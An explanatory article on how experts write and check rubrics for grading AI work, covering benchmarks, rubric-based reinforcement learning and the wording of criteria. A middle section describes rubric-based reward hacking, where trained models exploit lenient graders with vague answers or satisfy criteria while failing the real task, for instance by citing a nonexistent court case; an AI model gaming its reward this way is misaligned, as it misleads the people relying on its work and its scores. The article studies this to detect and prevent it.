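# Expert-written rubrics for grading AI work, and how models game them

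## What a grading rubric is and why AI work is graded with one

A grading rubric is a written list of what a good piece of work should contain or avoid. Usually an expert in the field writes the list, and a grader marks each item as met or not met. AI developers use rubrics to measure how well language models do professional work and, increasingly, to train the models to do it better.

AI work is graded with rubrics because most professional work has no answer key. A program can check the answer to a sum, but it can't check a legal memo in the same way, since two good lawyers will write different memos on the same facts and both may be fine. The same is true of other work products (whatever a task asks for), such as medical advice, a financial model or a research report. An expert can read a work product and judge it. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026),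 a study from the research organisation RAND, calls expert graders the gold standard, but also expensive and time-consuming.

### The alternatives

The cheapest way to grade an answer is to compare it with a known correct one or, for software, to run the code against a set of tests. This also leaves little to argue about. Where it works, other methods are rarely better, but few work products allow it. Programs that compare wording with a model answer handle harmless differences in phrasing badly, as Dev and colleagues point out. Even when a task has a correct final answer, that answer may be the smaller part of the work. OpenAI gives this as a reason for using rubrics in its life-science benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). According to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), a response can reach the right conclusion and still overlook an important limitation of the laboratory test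 behind it.

A grader can instead read the whole work product and give it one overall mark, say from 1 to 10. This works for any task, but the mark comes without reasons. A sound memo with a muddled structure might get a 6, and so might a tidy memo with the wrong conclusion. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) object that such marks combine many different qualities into one coarse signal.

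Experts can also choose between two work products. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that OpenAI released in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation saw a model's work product and a human professional's, both unlabeled, and ranked them. The strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons.

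This method captures an expert's whole judgement, including the parts nobody would have thought to write down, but it is very slow. An expert took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, which Patwardhan and colleagues price at $86. Each model needed nine comparisons on each of the 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. The experts also disagreed at times, scoring 71% on a measure of agreement that gives half credit when one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner. An automated grader that OpenAI trained to imitate them came close, scoring 66% against the experts, though it did less well on work by OpenAI's own stronger models. OpenAI wrote in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) that the grader was not reliable enough to replace the experts. A comparison also shows only which of two pieces of work is better, so the winner may still be bad.

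### How a rubric works

A rubric is an expert's written description of what to look for when grading a piece of work. The expert writes it in advance, and a cheaper grader, usually a language model, then uses it to grade the work. This is meant to keep the expert's judgement while paying for it only once.

In an invented example, a small firm has a two-year office lease, wants to leave after one year, and asks for a memo on its options. The lease lets the firm leave early if it gives six months' written notice and pays a fee of three months' rent, at $6,000 a month. A lawyer might write the following rubric, and the last column shows how a grader might mark one memo.

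| Criterion (invented) | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The memo states that the firm can leave early on six months' written notice | 5 | Met |
| The memo gives the fee for leaving early as $18,000 | 3 | Not met |
| The memo does not advise the firm to stop paying rent before the notice period ends | 2 | Met |

Each row holds one criterion, a single statement that is either true of the memo or not. The weight sets how much the criterion counts. The grader is the person or model that marks the criteria (papers also write "judge" or "verifier"), and the grader's decision on one criterion is a verdict. Adding up the weights of the criteria it meets gives this memo 7 points out of 10, but there are other ways to turn verdicts into a score. The wording of a criterion matters a great deal. For example, a grader who has never read the lease can still apply the second criterion because it includes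 the $18,000 figure. Chen and colleagues call yes-or-no rubrics like this one atomic, and distinguish them from analytic rubrics, where the grader scores several broad qualities separately.

The evidence is mixed on whether judging each criterion separately is more accurate than giving one overall score. Dev and colleagues tried five ways of having a language model grade with a rubric, on essays, biology tasks and attempts to draw harmful answers out of a chatbot, and compared the results with experts' scores. Giving the model the whole rubric and asking for a single score worked best. Breaking the rubric into separate criteria did consistently worse than the simpler approaches. The case for separate verdicts therefore rests mainly on letting anyone see which criterion a work product failed, and less on accuracy.

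### The classroom origin

Grading rubrics come from education. The word "rubric" goes back to the Latin for red. Monks copying sacred books began each major section with a large red letter, and "rubric" came to mean a section heading. Specialists who scored students' essays later used the word for their scoring rules, according to the education researcher James Popham's *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997). Popham thought rubrics were mainly useful for teaching. He recommended three to five criteria, each a teachable part of the skill, so that teachers could plan lessons around them and students could check their own work. He criticized rubrics whose criteria fitted only one task. He conceded that they made scoring faster and helped scorers agree, but said they gave teachers nothing to teach. He worried that teachers would mistake the test for the skill. Students drilled on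 one test may do well on it but poorly on a different test of the same skill.

Most rubrics for AI work are the kind Popham disliked, written for a single task. LifeSciBench has 19,020 criteria for 750 tasks, about 25 per task. Task-specific rubrics are a sensible choice for measurement, which requires graders to agree. They are a less obviously sensible choice for training models. A model in training meets thousands of different rubrics, so drilling on any single one should matter less than it does for a student. But that variety doesn't stop the model from learning habits that earn points on nearly all of them.

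### Measuring a model and training one

To measure a model, developers give it a set of tasks, grade each work product against the task's rubric and average the results. This process doesn't change the model. For LifeSciBench, 173 scientists wrote the tasks and 453 other experts reviewed them. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-Rosalind model scored at least 70%, the benchmark's threshold for success, on 36.1% of the tasks.

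Training changes the model through a procedure called reinforcement learning. In the version common in work on rubrics, the model writes several answers to the same task, and a grader scores each one. The training program then adjusts the model so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and answers below it less likely. Suppose a model writes four memos about the lease, and they earn 7, 5, 5 and 3 points. The average is 5, so the program makes the model more likely to write like the first memo and less likely to write like the last. The two memos that scored 5 have no effect. The program repeats this over thousands of tasks. The model is typically given the task but not the rubric, and its only feedback is the score.

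Before rubrics, this kind of training had its clearest successes in mathematics and coding, where a program can supply the score. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, was an early description of how to extend it to tasks without a checkable answer. They note that checking against a known answer is equivalent to using a rubric with one criterion, so adding more criteria is a natural way to generalise the method.

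The researchers gathered about 20,000 medical prompts and as many science ones, each with a reference answer. Language models, not experts, turned each reference answer into a rubric of about seven or eight criteria. Each criterion was labelled on a scale from "essential" to "optional", or as a "pitfall" if it described an error to avoid. The model being trained, the small Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, graded them. One pass through either set would produce about 320,000 answers, too many for human experts to grade.

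The best rubric method beat training on a single overall mark from 1 to 10 by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain was 7%. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt worked less well than using rubrics written for each prompt.

A smaller experiment, which trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, helps to show where the gain came from.

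| What the grader had in view during training | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| The answer and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric alone added about 8 points, and so did a reference answer alone. Putting the reference answer into the rubric added 12. So rubrics helped, but a good part of the benefit came from the expert knowledge in them, and a grader could get much of that knowledge by reading a good answer.

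In the paper's best method, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of adding up separate verdicts. This fits what Dev and colleagues later found about grading accuracy. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded answers both in training and on the HealthBench test, so some of the 31% may reflect answers that suit GPT-4o-mini in particular. The multiple-choice result is much harder to explain that way, but it is also much smaller.

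### Reward hacking and its two routes

The score in training stands in for something people want, such as a memo that a client can rely on. Reward hacking happens when the score no longer reflects that goal. *RubricArmor* (2026) defines it strictly as the score rising while the true goal suffers. Rubric hacking, in a slightly looser sense, means raising a rubric score without a matching gain in quality, by exploiting the grader's errors or the rubric's gaps. A model can do this without intent, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely regardless of why they scored high.

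Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two routes, which call for different remedies.

One is credit for a criterion that the work product did not meet. For example, a memo on the lease might say "early exit may be possible, subject to notice". The rubric requires the memo to specify six months' written notice, but a lenient grader marks the criterion as met anyway. If that happens often enough, the model learns to write vaguely. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as exploiting hidden biases in the grader. To detect it, Mahmoud and colleagues regrade the same answers on the same rubric with three stronger models that take no part in training, and look for criteria that the training grader marked as met but all three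 reject. The choice of training grader matters a lot. GPT-4o-mini, the grader in *Rubrics as Rewards*, matched the majority of the three on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, matched the majority on 92% of both.

The other way to game a rubric is to meet its criteria without solving the task. A memo could state the notice period, give the fee as $18,000, avoid any bad advice about rent, and then base its main recommendation on a court case that does not exist. It could bury the notice period and the fee in thirty pages, or never say whether the firm should leave. Each of these memos earns 10 out of 10 on the invented rubric. Some definitions of reward hacking don't cover this. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for instance, treats reward hacking as learning to cater to the training grader's preferences. To detect the problem, Mahmoud and colleagues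 give strong models one answer from before training and one from after, and ask which is better overall without showing them the rubric. If the later answer wins with the rubric in view but loses without it, the rubric has left out something that matters. A more accurate grader would not help with these memos, because every criterion was already graded correctly.

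## How experts write and check the criteria

A grader can only give credit for what the rubric's author thought to write down, so benchmark builders put a lot of effort into choosing authors and checking their drafts. In the full process, which not every project follows, they select experts, who write a task and a reference answer (an example of good work on that task) and then draft the criteria. A second expert reviews the draft, and someone tries it out on real work.

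### Selecting experts and writing the task

Mercor, a company that runs a marketplace for expert work, built APEX-v1-extended, a benchmark of 400 tasks from investment banking, management consulting, corporate law and primary care medicine. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mercor chose the experts who wrote the tasks and rubrics. Candidates had a 30-to-45-minute interview, and those who did well took a paid one-to-two-hour test of how well they could write both. Mercor kept giving feedback during the project and let underperformers go. The 137 experts who contributed had more than seven years of industry experience on average.

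It makes sense to test rubric writing separately, because a good lawyer may write poor criteria. The lawyer can recognize a bad lease memo and still write a criterion like "gives sensible advice on notice", which nobody else can apply. ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, used a similar filter for a benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks. Candidates took an exam in their field and then completed a trial assignment, which a senior annotator reviewed (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Xpertbench*). ByteDance also limited each expert to three tasks to keep the set varied.

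The experts draw the tasks from their own work. Mercor's tasks would take a professional an estimated 2.7 hours on average. Mercor's experts start writing a rubric only after a reviewer has approved the task. Otherwise, a flaw in the task could spoil every criterion that depends on it.

Task writers often make their tasks harder on purpose. Contributors to APEX-Agents, a later Mercor benchmark, could test their drafts on three leading models and revise them in response (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, *APEX-Agents*, 2026). ByteDance also favoured tasks that it expected models to fail. Scores on benchmarks like these probably understate how well models would do on everyday work, and the tasks lean towards whatever the models of the time got wrong.

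The files that come with a task need checking too. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) describes a benchmark of 223 workplace scenarios in which the obvious reading is wrong. During development, Maloo found files that gave away what the rubric required. A note in one contract file described some terms as "Surprisingly loose", so a model could have earned credit for spotting them just by repeating the note. Maloo rewrote such files to contain only the raw facts.

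### The reference answer and the first draft

APEX-Agents has 480 tasks, which a model carries out using the files and software of a simulated project. For each task, an expert wrote a reference answer, which Vidgen and colleagues call a gold output, and graded it by hand against the rubric. If the expert's own answer fails a criterion, either the answer or the criterion needs fixing. This check takes little effort and catches criteria that demand something the expert didn't bother to do.

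Grading the reference memo against the rubric can't catch a point the expert forgot altogether. Suppose the lease in the earlier example says that notice counts only if it arrives by registered post, and the lawyer overlooks this. The point will be missing from both the memo and the rubric, so the memo will still get full marks.

The largest projects need many authors. For *PRBench*, a set of 1,100 law and finance tasks from Scale AI, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals to write 19,356 criteria. The lawyers needed a law degree, and the finance experts needed a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years of experience. To weight a criterion, an author first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level. Choosing the level first was meant to make the weights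 less arbitrary. The weights run from 10 to −10, with negative weights for things a good answer avoids, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

The physician-written HealthBench is larger still, with 48,562 criteria according to Akyürek and colleagues. In October 2026, Scale Labs introduced DistressBench, for which licensed clinicians wrote 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and the rubrics for grading them.

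### What to leave out

The hardest part of drafting a rubric may be knowing when to stop adding criteria. A lawyer could easily add ten more to the lease rubric, such as criteria on subletting or the tone of the notice letter. Each might be defensible, but together they would change what the score measures. The notice period is worth 5 of the original rubric's 10 points. With ten one-point additions, it would be worth 5 of 20, and a memo that got it wrong could still score 75%.

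Mercor's rubrics shrank from an average of 29.09 criteria per task in the first version of APEX to 14.81 in the extended version. Bencheck and colleagues say this happened because new tasks came with fewer criteria and the team removed "excess" criteria from the old ones. Length varies by field, from about 12 criteria in investment banking to about 18 in medicine.

APEX-Agents averages only 4.06 criteria per rubric because it includes only what a task needs in order to count as complete. Its tasks differ from those behind the 14.81 average, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Many of the banking tasks require a single figure as the answer, and their rubrics average 2.93 criteria. A rubric that short can still be hard to satisfy, because a model may need to get a dozen intermediate numbers right to reach the graded figure.

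PRBench has between 10 and 30 criteria per task. The experts who wrote them had to cover every aspect of a perfect answer, including "nice-to-have" details with weights of 1 to 3. Whether a short or long list is better depends on its purpose. A short list of essentials shows whether the job is done, while a longer one separates good work from slightly better work and, in training, gives a model credit for partial progress. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the share of criteria met may be more useful for training than their own pass-or-fail measure. But a long list also gives a model more ways to earn points on things that matter little, which is a bigger problem in training than in measurement.

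### Review and trial runs

In most of these projects, a second expert reviews the criteria. ByteDance's reviewers check the facts, wording and weight of every criterion and return the draft until they have no objections. Senior experts then spot-check about 30% of the tasks. For PRBench, a second expert edited each draft and sent comments to the author. At the end of the project, independent experts marked whether they agreed with each criterion in the finished rubrics, and they agreed 93.9% of the time.

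That figure is reassuring about the criteria in the rubrics, but it is little evidence of whether any are missing. Accepting a reasonable criterion is also much easier than coming up with one. A tougher test is to have two people separately write rubrics for the same task. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for *RubricBench*, a test of how well rubrics pick out the better of two answers. A senior reviewer merged each pair of rubrics and kept only the points they agreed on. This removes individual quirks but may also remove a good point that only one writer noticed.

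The best check in these projects is probably the trial that Vidgen and colleagues ran on APEX-Agents. They gave 96 of the 480 tasks to experts who had neither written nor reviewed them. These experts did the work from scratch, which showed whether each task was possible and its rubric fair. The trial revealed a minor problem with the instructions, the rubric or the accompanying data in 10% of the tasks. The team fixed these and made the same kinds of corrections across the rest of the benchmark.

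All 96 tasks had already been through several rounds of review, so the trial caught problems that the reviewers had missed. A reviewer reads the task with the author's rubric at hand and can easily adopt the author's way of thinking, while someone doing the task without the rubric has to rely on the task alone. But trials take a lot of time. The tasks took 1.37 hours each on average, or about 130 hours in total, and covering the whole benchmark would have taken more than 600.

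Rubrics written by experts aren't always good. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a system that writes rubrics automatically, reviewed many expert rubrics to find some to compare with its own, and left out many datasets.

### How much of the writing a model can do

Experts' time is the main cost of writing and checking criteria. In APEX, PRBench and HealthBench, experts write the criteria themselves. ByteDance saves effort by having a language model draft them from the task and the expert's reference answer. An expert then rewrites the draft and sets the weights, and another expert reviews the result. However, an expert who starts from a plausible draft may be slower to notice what is missing. For KWBench, Maloo used practitioners mainly to confirm that each scenario was realistic, that it would challenge a senior person, and that the recorded reasoning matched how an experienced practitioner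 would think.

Training can require tens of thousands of rubrics, and models often write them entirely. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), a model writes criteria from several points of view. One prompt describes the model as a senior expert with more than 15 years in the field, and another has it write from a teacher's perspective. The expert prompt may bring out knowledge already in the model, but it can't add what an expert learns from years of work.

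Zhang and colleagues measured how much this reduces accuracy. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one, and favoured hard cases, such as pairs in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. A language model then picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with a human-written one. The model and the human writers saw only the instructions, not the answers, when they wrote their rubrics. The table gives the share of correct choices for four of the models.

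| Model choosing the better answer | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The models' own rubrics helped a little, and the human rubrics added a further 22 to 28 points. Extra computing effort made almost no difference, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with 32 of its own rubrics than with 4. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria picked at random from the human rubric, compared with 58% with a full rubric of its own.

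The main problem was that the models' rubrics tested for the wrong things. In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards an answer for pointing out that the rate is missing and asking for it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards an answer that assumes 3% and marks down the one that asks. Across five automatic methods, the models' rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of their own criteria matched nothing in the human version. Zhang and colleagues call these extra criteria hallucinations, which seems harsh, since some may be sensible points the people who wrote the rubrics left out.

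The gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that mislead models. Much stronger models have since come out and may write better rubrics. Still, the size of the gap is hard to reconcile with the HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, in which model-written rubrics worked about as well as physicians'.

The reference answer is probably the explanation, since those model-written rubrics drew on a good answer and the ones written without it did less well. Models seem able to phrase criteria well enough, but without a good answer to work from they often miss which points matter. If so, ByteDance's arrangement is a reasonable use of expensive experts. The expert does the task properly once, the model turns the answer into criteria, and the expert corrects them.

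There is also some evidence that a small amount of expert writing can improve a model considerably. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that training on about 1,000 expert-curated examples raised a model's score on a separately written benchmark by 8.4 points. The researchers credit experts with working out what a user really wants and with wording criteria so that graders read them as intended. They call their comparison with machine-written rubrics only suggestive, because the models and training methods differed.

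### Knowledge that experts use but do not state

Experts can't write down everything they know. An editor may feel that a paragraph is in the wrong place long before they can say why. Such knowledge is often called tacit, and it limits any rubric that relies on experts to spell out their standards.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, makes an older case for fixed items that doesn't require experts to spell out everything. Dawes compared experts' overall predictions with simple formulas that added up a few relevant measures, such as test scores and past grades. The formulas usually predicted better, even when every measure had the same weight. He concluded that people are good at picking out what matters but bad at combining it in their heads. With a rubric, too, the expert chooses the items and a formula combines them.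 But Dawes could check predictions against later outcomes, such as how well students did. A lease memo rarely has an outcome like that, so researchers usually have to compare a rubric's score with another expert's opinion. Dev and colleagues made that comparison and found the reverse, that a language model's single overall score was closer to the experts' than its separate verdicts were.

Another option is to infer experts' standards from their work. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) took published computer science papers and removed one section from each, such as the introduction. A language model then wrote a replacement of about the same length. When other models compared the two versions without a rubric, they chose the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. With rubrics from a standard automatic method, the replacement scored higher every time.

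The rubrics had made things worse. They listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey, so the models' replacements met the criteria by cramming in material from the whole paper. The human authors lost points because they had deliberately left out much of that material, which belonged elsewhere. Knowing what to leave out is a large part of writing an introduction, but it is easy to overlook when writing a checklist.

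Li and colleagues then had a model repeatedly revise the instructions for generating rubrics, to make the human sections score higher than the model-written ones. They used only 13 papers. On the five held back for checking, the average score of the human sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, and that of the model-written sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The revised rubrics rewarded selectiveness and concision more than coverage. Letting the rubric-writing model see the original section widened the human sections' lead further. This fits the point about reference answers, although a rubric drawn from one answer will favour that answer.

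Rubrics tuned to prefer human writing might only detect whether a human wrote a text, not how good it is. To test this, Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.6's writing with human papers of varying quality. The best-written papers outscored the model's writing by 1.39 points and the worst-written by only 0.37, so the rubrics seem to track quality to some extent.

They also trained a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the new rubrics. Its score for paper sections rose from 8.1 to 9.6, on a scale where the human originals score 10. But after the first round of training, its score on the next set of rubrics had dropped from 10.4 to 7.0, because even rubrics tuned to expert writing had missed something that the next set covered. A second round of training brought the score back.

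The human check consisted of only 38 blind comparisons, all judged by the researchers themselves, and the paper sections came from their own papers. They preferred the trained model's paper sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2, and its story passages by 19 to 1. They compared the trained model with the untrained one, not with the experts' originals, so the results show that it improved but not that it writes as well as an expert. On Wikipedia articles, training raised its score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), when Meta first described the method in September 2026, Jason Weston, one of the researchers, wrote on X that "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)", but the evidence falls well short of that claim.

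Maloo captures experts' unstated knowledge by recording mistakes. The notes for each KWBench task include the expert's reasoning, the one insight that separates a correct analysis from a plausible wrong one, and the wrong answer that models usually give. The most important criteria target that wrong answer. In one scenario, a company receives a takeover offer with a 48-hour deadline and a clause that stops it from talking to other buyers. A competent but naive response would be to value the company and compare that with the offer. An experienced dealmaker sees the terms as a sign that the buyer thinks the company is worth more. Many experts would find it easier to correct a junior colleague's draft than to define good judgement in the abstract, so recording mistakes seems a promising way to capture what they know, though it only covers mistakes that somebody has thought of.

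### Disagreement between experts

Experts sometimes disagree about their standards even when they can state them clearly. Some of this disagreement comes from vague tasks. For example, two lawyers may give different advice on ending a lease because each has a different country's law in mind. Partly for this reason, Akyürek and colleagues encouraged task writers to indicate the relevant jurisdiction in the task.

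Experts still disagree on some tasks, however precisely the tasks are written. One lawyer might tell the firm to give notice now, while another might tell it to negotiate with the landlord first. A rubric writer can side with one of them, accept either answer or leave the question out. Many projects leave such questions out. ByteDance dropped tasks that depended on subjective preference, and Zhang and colleagues removed subjective criteria from their rubrics. This makes grading more consistent, but it also removes some of the decisions that clients pay experts most to make. A high score is then weak evidence that a model can make those decisions well.

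Experts who accept a criterion may still disagree on whether an answer meets it. Akyürek and colleagues had pairs of experts grade the same answers to 101 tasks. Their agreement was 0.589 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

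## What makes a criterion binary, self-contained and unambiguous

Careful wording can reduce disagreement between graders. To help with this, Akyürek and colleagues gave the people who wrote PRBench's rubrics five rules. Each criterion had to be correct and precise. It had to be objective, meaning that it is either true or false of an answer and most readers would agree which. It also had to be self-contained, with all the information a grader needs, and atomic, checking only one thing. Together, the criteria in a rubric had to cover everything that matters without repeating one another. The researchers then used an automated check to look for criteria that broke the rules.

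Other guides list much the same rules. *Rubricon* adds that no criterion should refer to another, so that a grader can apply each one alone. Bencheck and colleagues compare criteria to unit tests, the small automatic checks programmers write for pieces of code. A criterion, like a unit test, should give the same result whoever applies it, although a grader still has to read the memo to apply it.

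Each of these three requirements prevents a particular kind of grading error, but each also has a drawback. To illustrate both with an invented example, suppose a small firm has paid a designer as a contractor for two years and asks an adviser whether to continue. The tax authority may decide that the designer was an employee and bill the firm for $12,000 a year in unpaid payroll tax. The adviser starts a rubric for grading a memo on the question with this criterion: "The memo handles the tax risk well."

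### A yes-or-no verdict

A binary criterion allows only two verdicts, which prevents errors that come from graders using a scale differently. A strict grader might rate a memo's treatment of tax risk 5 out of 10 and a generous one 8, even if they think equally well of it. With a yes-or-no question, graders can still draw the line between yes and no in different places, but they have fewer ways to differ.

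Binary criteria don't capture degrees of quality. Suppose a criterion accepts estimates of the tax bill between $23,000 and $25,000. Memos with estimates of $26,000 and $2,400 would both fail, though the first would be far more useful to the firm. In training, a criterion that every answer in a group fails has no effect, even if some came close.

Medical schools have tried partial credit as a compromise. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, describe a final-year practical exam in which a student who measures blood pressure to within 5% gets full credit, and one who gets within 10% gets part of it. When they rescored one sitting with no partial credit and every item worth the same, eight students crossed the pass mark in one direction or the other. Those eight were 3% of all the students but, they estimate, about 30% of those near the borderline.

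An author can get a similar effect from binary criteria by writing one for an estimate within 5% and another for an estimate within 10%. A memo whose estimate is within 5% meets both. PRBench's rules discourage this kind of overlap, but it is useful here.

### Words that graders read the same way

"Handles the tax risk well" is already a yes-or-no question. Its problem is the word "well", which two graders could easily interpret differently. Outlier's *How to write rubrics that teach AI to think*, a guide for people who write rubrics, suggests a simple test: could two graders, working separately, reach the same verdict without discussing it? The adviser's second attempt does better:

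"The memo identifies the main tax risk, correctly estimates its cost and recommends a way to reduce it."

A grader who knows the tax rules now has much less room for personal taste. But unlike "well", the rewritten criterion doesn't cover how serious the memo makes the risk sound, or whether the warning is on the first page or in a footnote. Both matter to the firm and are harder to put into a criterion.

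Outlier's guide replaces "The response is concise" with "The response is 500 words or fewer", and "well-formatted" with a requirement for bullet points or a numbered list. Graders would agree on the new criteria, but those criteria don't measure the same qualities. The word limit would pass a padded 490-word answer and fail a concise 600-word answer to a hard question. The formatting criterion is worse because, in training, it would reward lists even where ordinary paragraphs would read better. A word limit makes sense when the client has asked for one, but otherwise it is a poor substitute for concision.

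A rubric can also keep the subjective word and explain it. *RIFT*, a classification of the ways rubrics fail (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), allows words like "clear" if the rubric gives examples or a rule for applying them. Its sample rule counts an explanation as clear if it defines the term and gives one example. This rule is cruder than an expert's idea of clarity, but it shows the grader what the rubric's author was trying to reward.

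Negative wording can also confuse a grader. If a criterion says the memo "does not advise" something, "not met" means the memo does advise it. PRBench avoids this by always describing something that might be present. Its negatively weighted criterion about the tax code, for example, reads "The response discusses IRC Section 355", so the grader only has to look for the discussion.

### Everything the grader needs

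The adviser's second attempt still requires a grader who knows the tax rules. Anyone else would have to look up the answer, guess, or trust the memo's own account. A self-contained version supplies the facts:

"The memo says that the tax authority may treat the designer as an employee, estimates the unpaid tax at $24,000 (accept $23,000 to $25,000), and recommends a way to reduce the risk, such as moving the designer onto the payroll."

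How much a criterion has to include depends on what else the grader can see. *Rubricon*'s grader gets only the answer and a single criterion, not the original task, so a criterion like "gives the correct notice period" would be useless.

Bencheck and colleagues publish a complete example from investment banking, in which the private equity firm TPG is considering buying a European distributor of heating and cooling supplies. The model receives a spreadsheet of the company's projections and must assume that payroll in the core business will grow by 7% a year instead of 5%. It must then calculate the returns if TPG sells at the end of the 2028 financial year for 15 times annual earnings, or a year later for 16 times. The rubric has ten criteria, five for each sale date. The first requires the model to calculate "the Net IRR for LPs", which is the investors' annual return after fees, as 29.79%,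 and accepts anything from 29.49% to 30.09%.

Someone who has never heard of a leveraged buyout could grade this criterion by finding the net return for the 2028 sale in the answer and checking whether it falls in the range. An expert has already calculated the 29.79%. All ten criteria allow about 1% either way, which is enough to absorb rounding differences but would also let through any mistake that changed the result by less than that.

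The criterion works only because the task specifies the order in which everyone gets paid, the 8% annual return that investors must receive before the fund's managers take a share of the profit, the size of that share, how to round the results, and what "total equity value created" means. Without these instructions, two competent bankers could report different returns and both be right. Real clients are rarely so precise, so part of a banker's job is choosing sensible conventions, a skill this rubric can't measure.

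The rubric also can't measure how well the model interprets the numbers. Selling in 2028 gives the higher annual return (29.79% against 27.36%), but selling in 2029 gives investors more money in total (3.35 times what they put in, against 2.84 times). TPG would presumably want to know about this trade-off, but the task requires only the figures, and no criterion rewards pointing it out. Authors who need answers that anyone can check may end up choosing tasks that have such answers.

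The more obvious problem with writing the answer into a criterion is that a good alternative can fail. An adviser who included likely penalties and put the designer's tax bill at $29,000 would fail the criterion above, although the firm might find that figure more useful. Similarly, one of PRBench's legal tasks concerns a client in New Hampshire charged with wiretapping for filming a police officer. The rubric gives 10 points for citing the court decision *Glik v. Cunniffe*, so an answer that made the same argument from another good case would lose those points.

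Outlier's guide describes the heart of rubric design as the tension between grading objectively and leaving room for different good answers. Rubric writers can reduce this tension with ranges, lists of acceptable answers and phrases like "such as". But in subjects where experts approach the same problem in many ways, no list of acceptable answers is likely to be complete.

### One thing at a time

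The adviser's criterion now has three parts, and a memo might get two of them right. One grader would fail it and another might let it pass because most of it is there. Splitting the criterion avoids this and shows which part went wrong:

- The memo says that the tax authority may treat the designer as an employee.
- The memo estimates the unpaid tax at $24,000 (accept $23,000 to $25,000).
- The memo recommends at least one way to reduce the risk, such as moving the designer onto the payroll.

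PRBench does not always follow its own rule. In one finance task, about how a bank can keep enough cash available in a crisis, a 10-point criterion requires an answer to state "all 4" steps in a list, so an answer with three earns none of the points. Another criterion requires at least five of seven listed assumptions. This form accepts different combinations of good points, but it scores an answer with four assumptions the same as one with none.

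It isn't always obvious when to stop splitting a criterion. The second criterion in the list above could become two, one for giving any estimate and one for giving the right estimate. A memo with a wrong estimate would then earn some credit, which the adviser may or may not want.

Splitting can also lose the connection between the parts. A memo could correctly conclude that the designer may count as an employee, support this with the bad argument that the designer sends invoices late, and still meet the first criterion. Or it could estimate the bill at $24,000, later tell the firm that the risk is too small to worry about, and still meet all three criteria. A human expert reading the whole memo would notice either problem immediately. This may be one reason Dev and colleagues, in RAND's comparison of grading methods, got less accurate results from separate criteria than from a single score.

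The best remedy is probably to make the connection its own criterion. The adviser could add: "The memo gives the firm's control over the designer's working hours as a reason why the tax authority may treat the designer as an employee." This criterion mentions two facts but checks only whether the memo links them. However, the rubric's author has to anticipate which connections matter, and a long memo contains many.

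### No gaps and no repetition

PRBench's last rule applies to the rubric as a whole. Criteria should not repeat each other, because repetition makes one mistake count several times. Qi and colleagues suggest removing a criterion and checking whether the rubric still evaluates the same things. If only the points have changed, the criterion was redundant.

The wiretapping rubric comes close to failing this test. Four of its criteria concern whether the officer could expect a conversation to be private. One covers public places in general, one the public setting in this case, one the inside of the house, and one the house and driveway together. The last three are worth 8 points each. A lawyer could defend keeping them separate, since the law may treat a home differently from a driveway, but an answer that overlooks this one argument loses many points.

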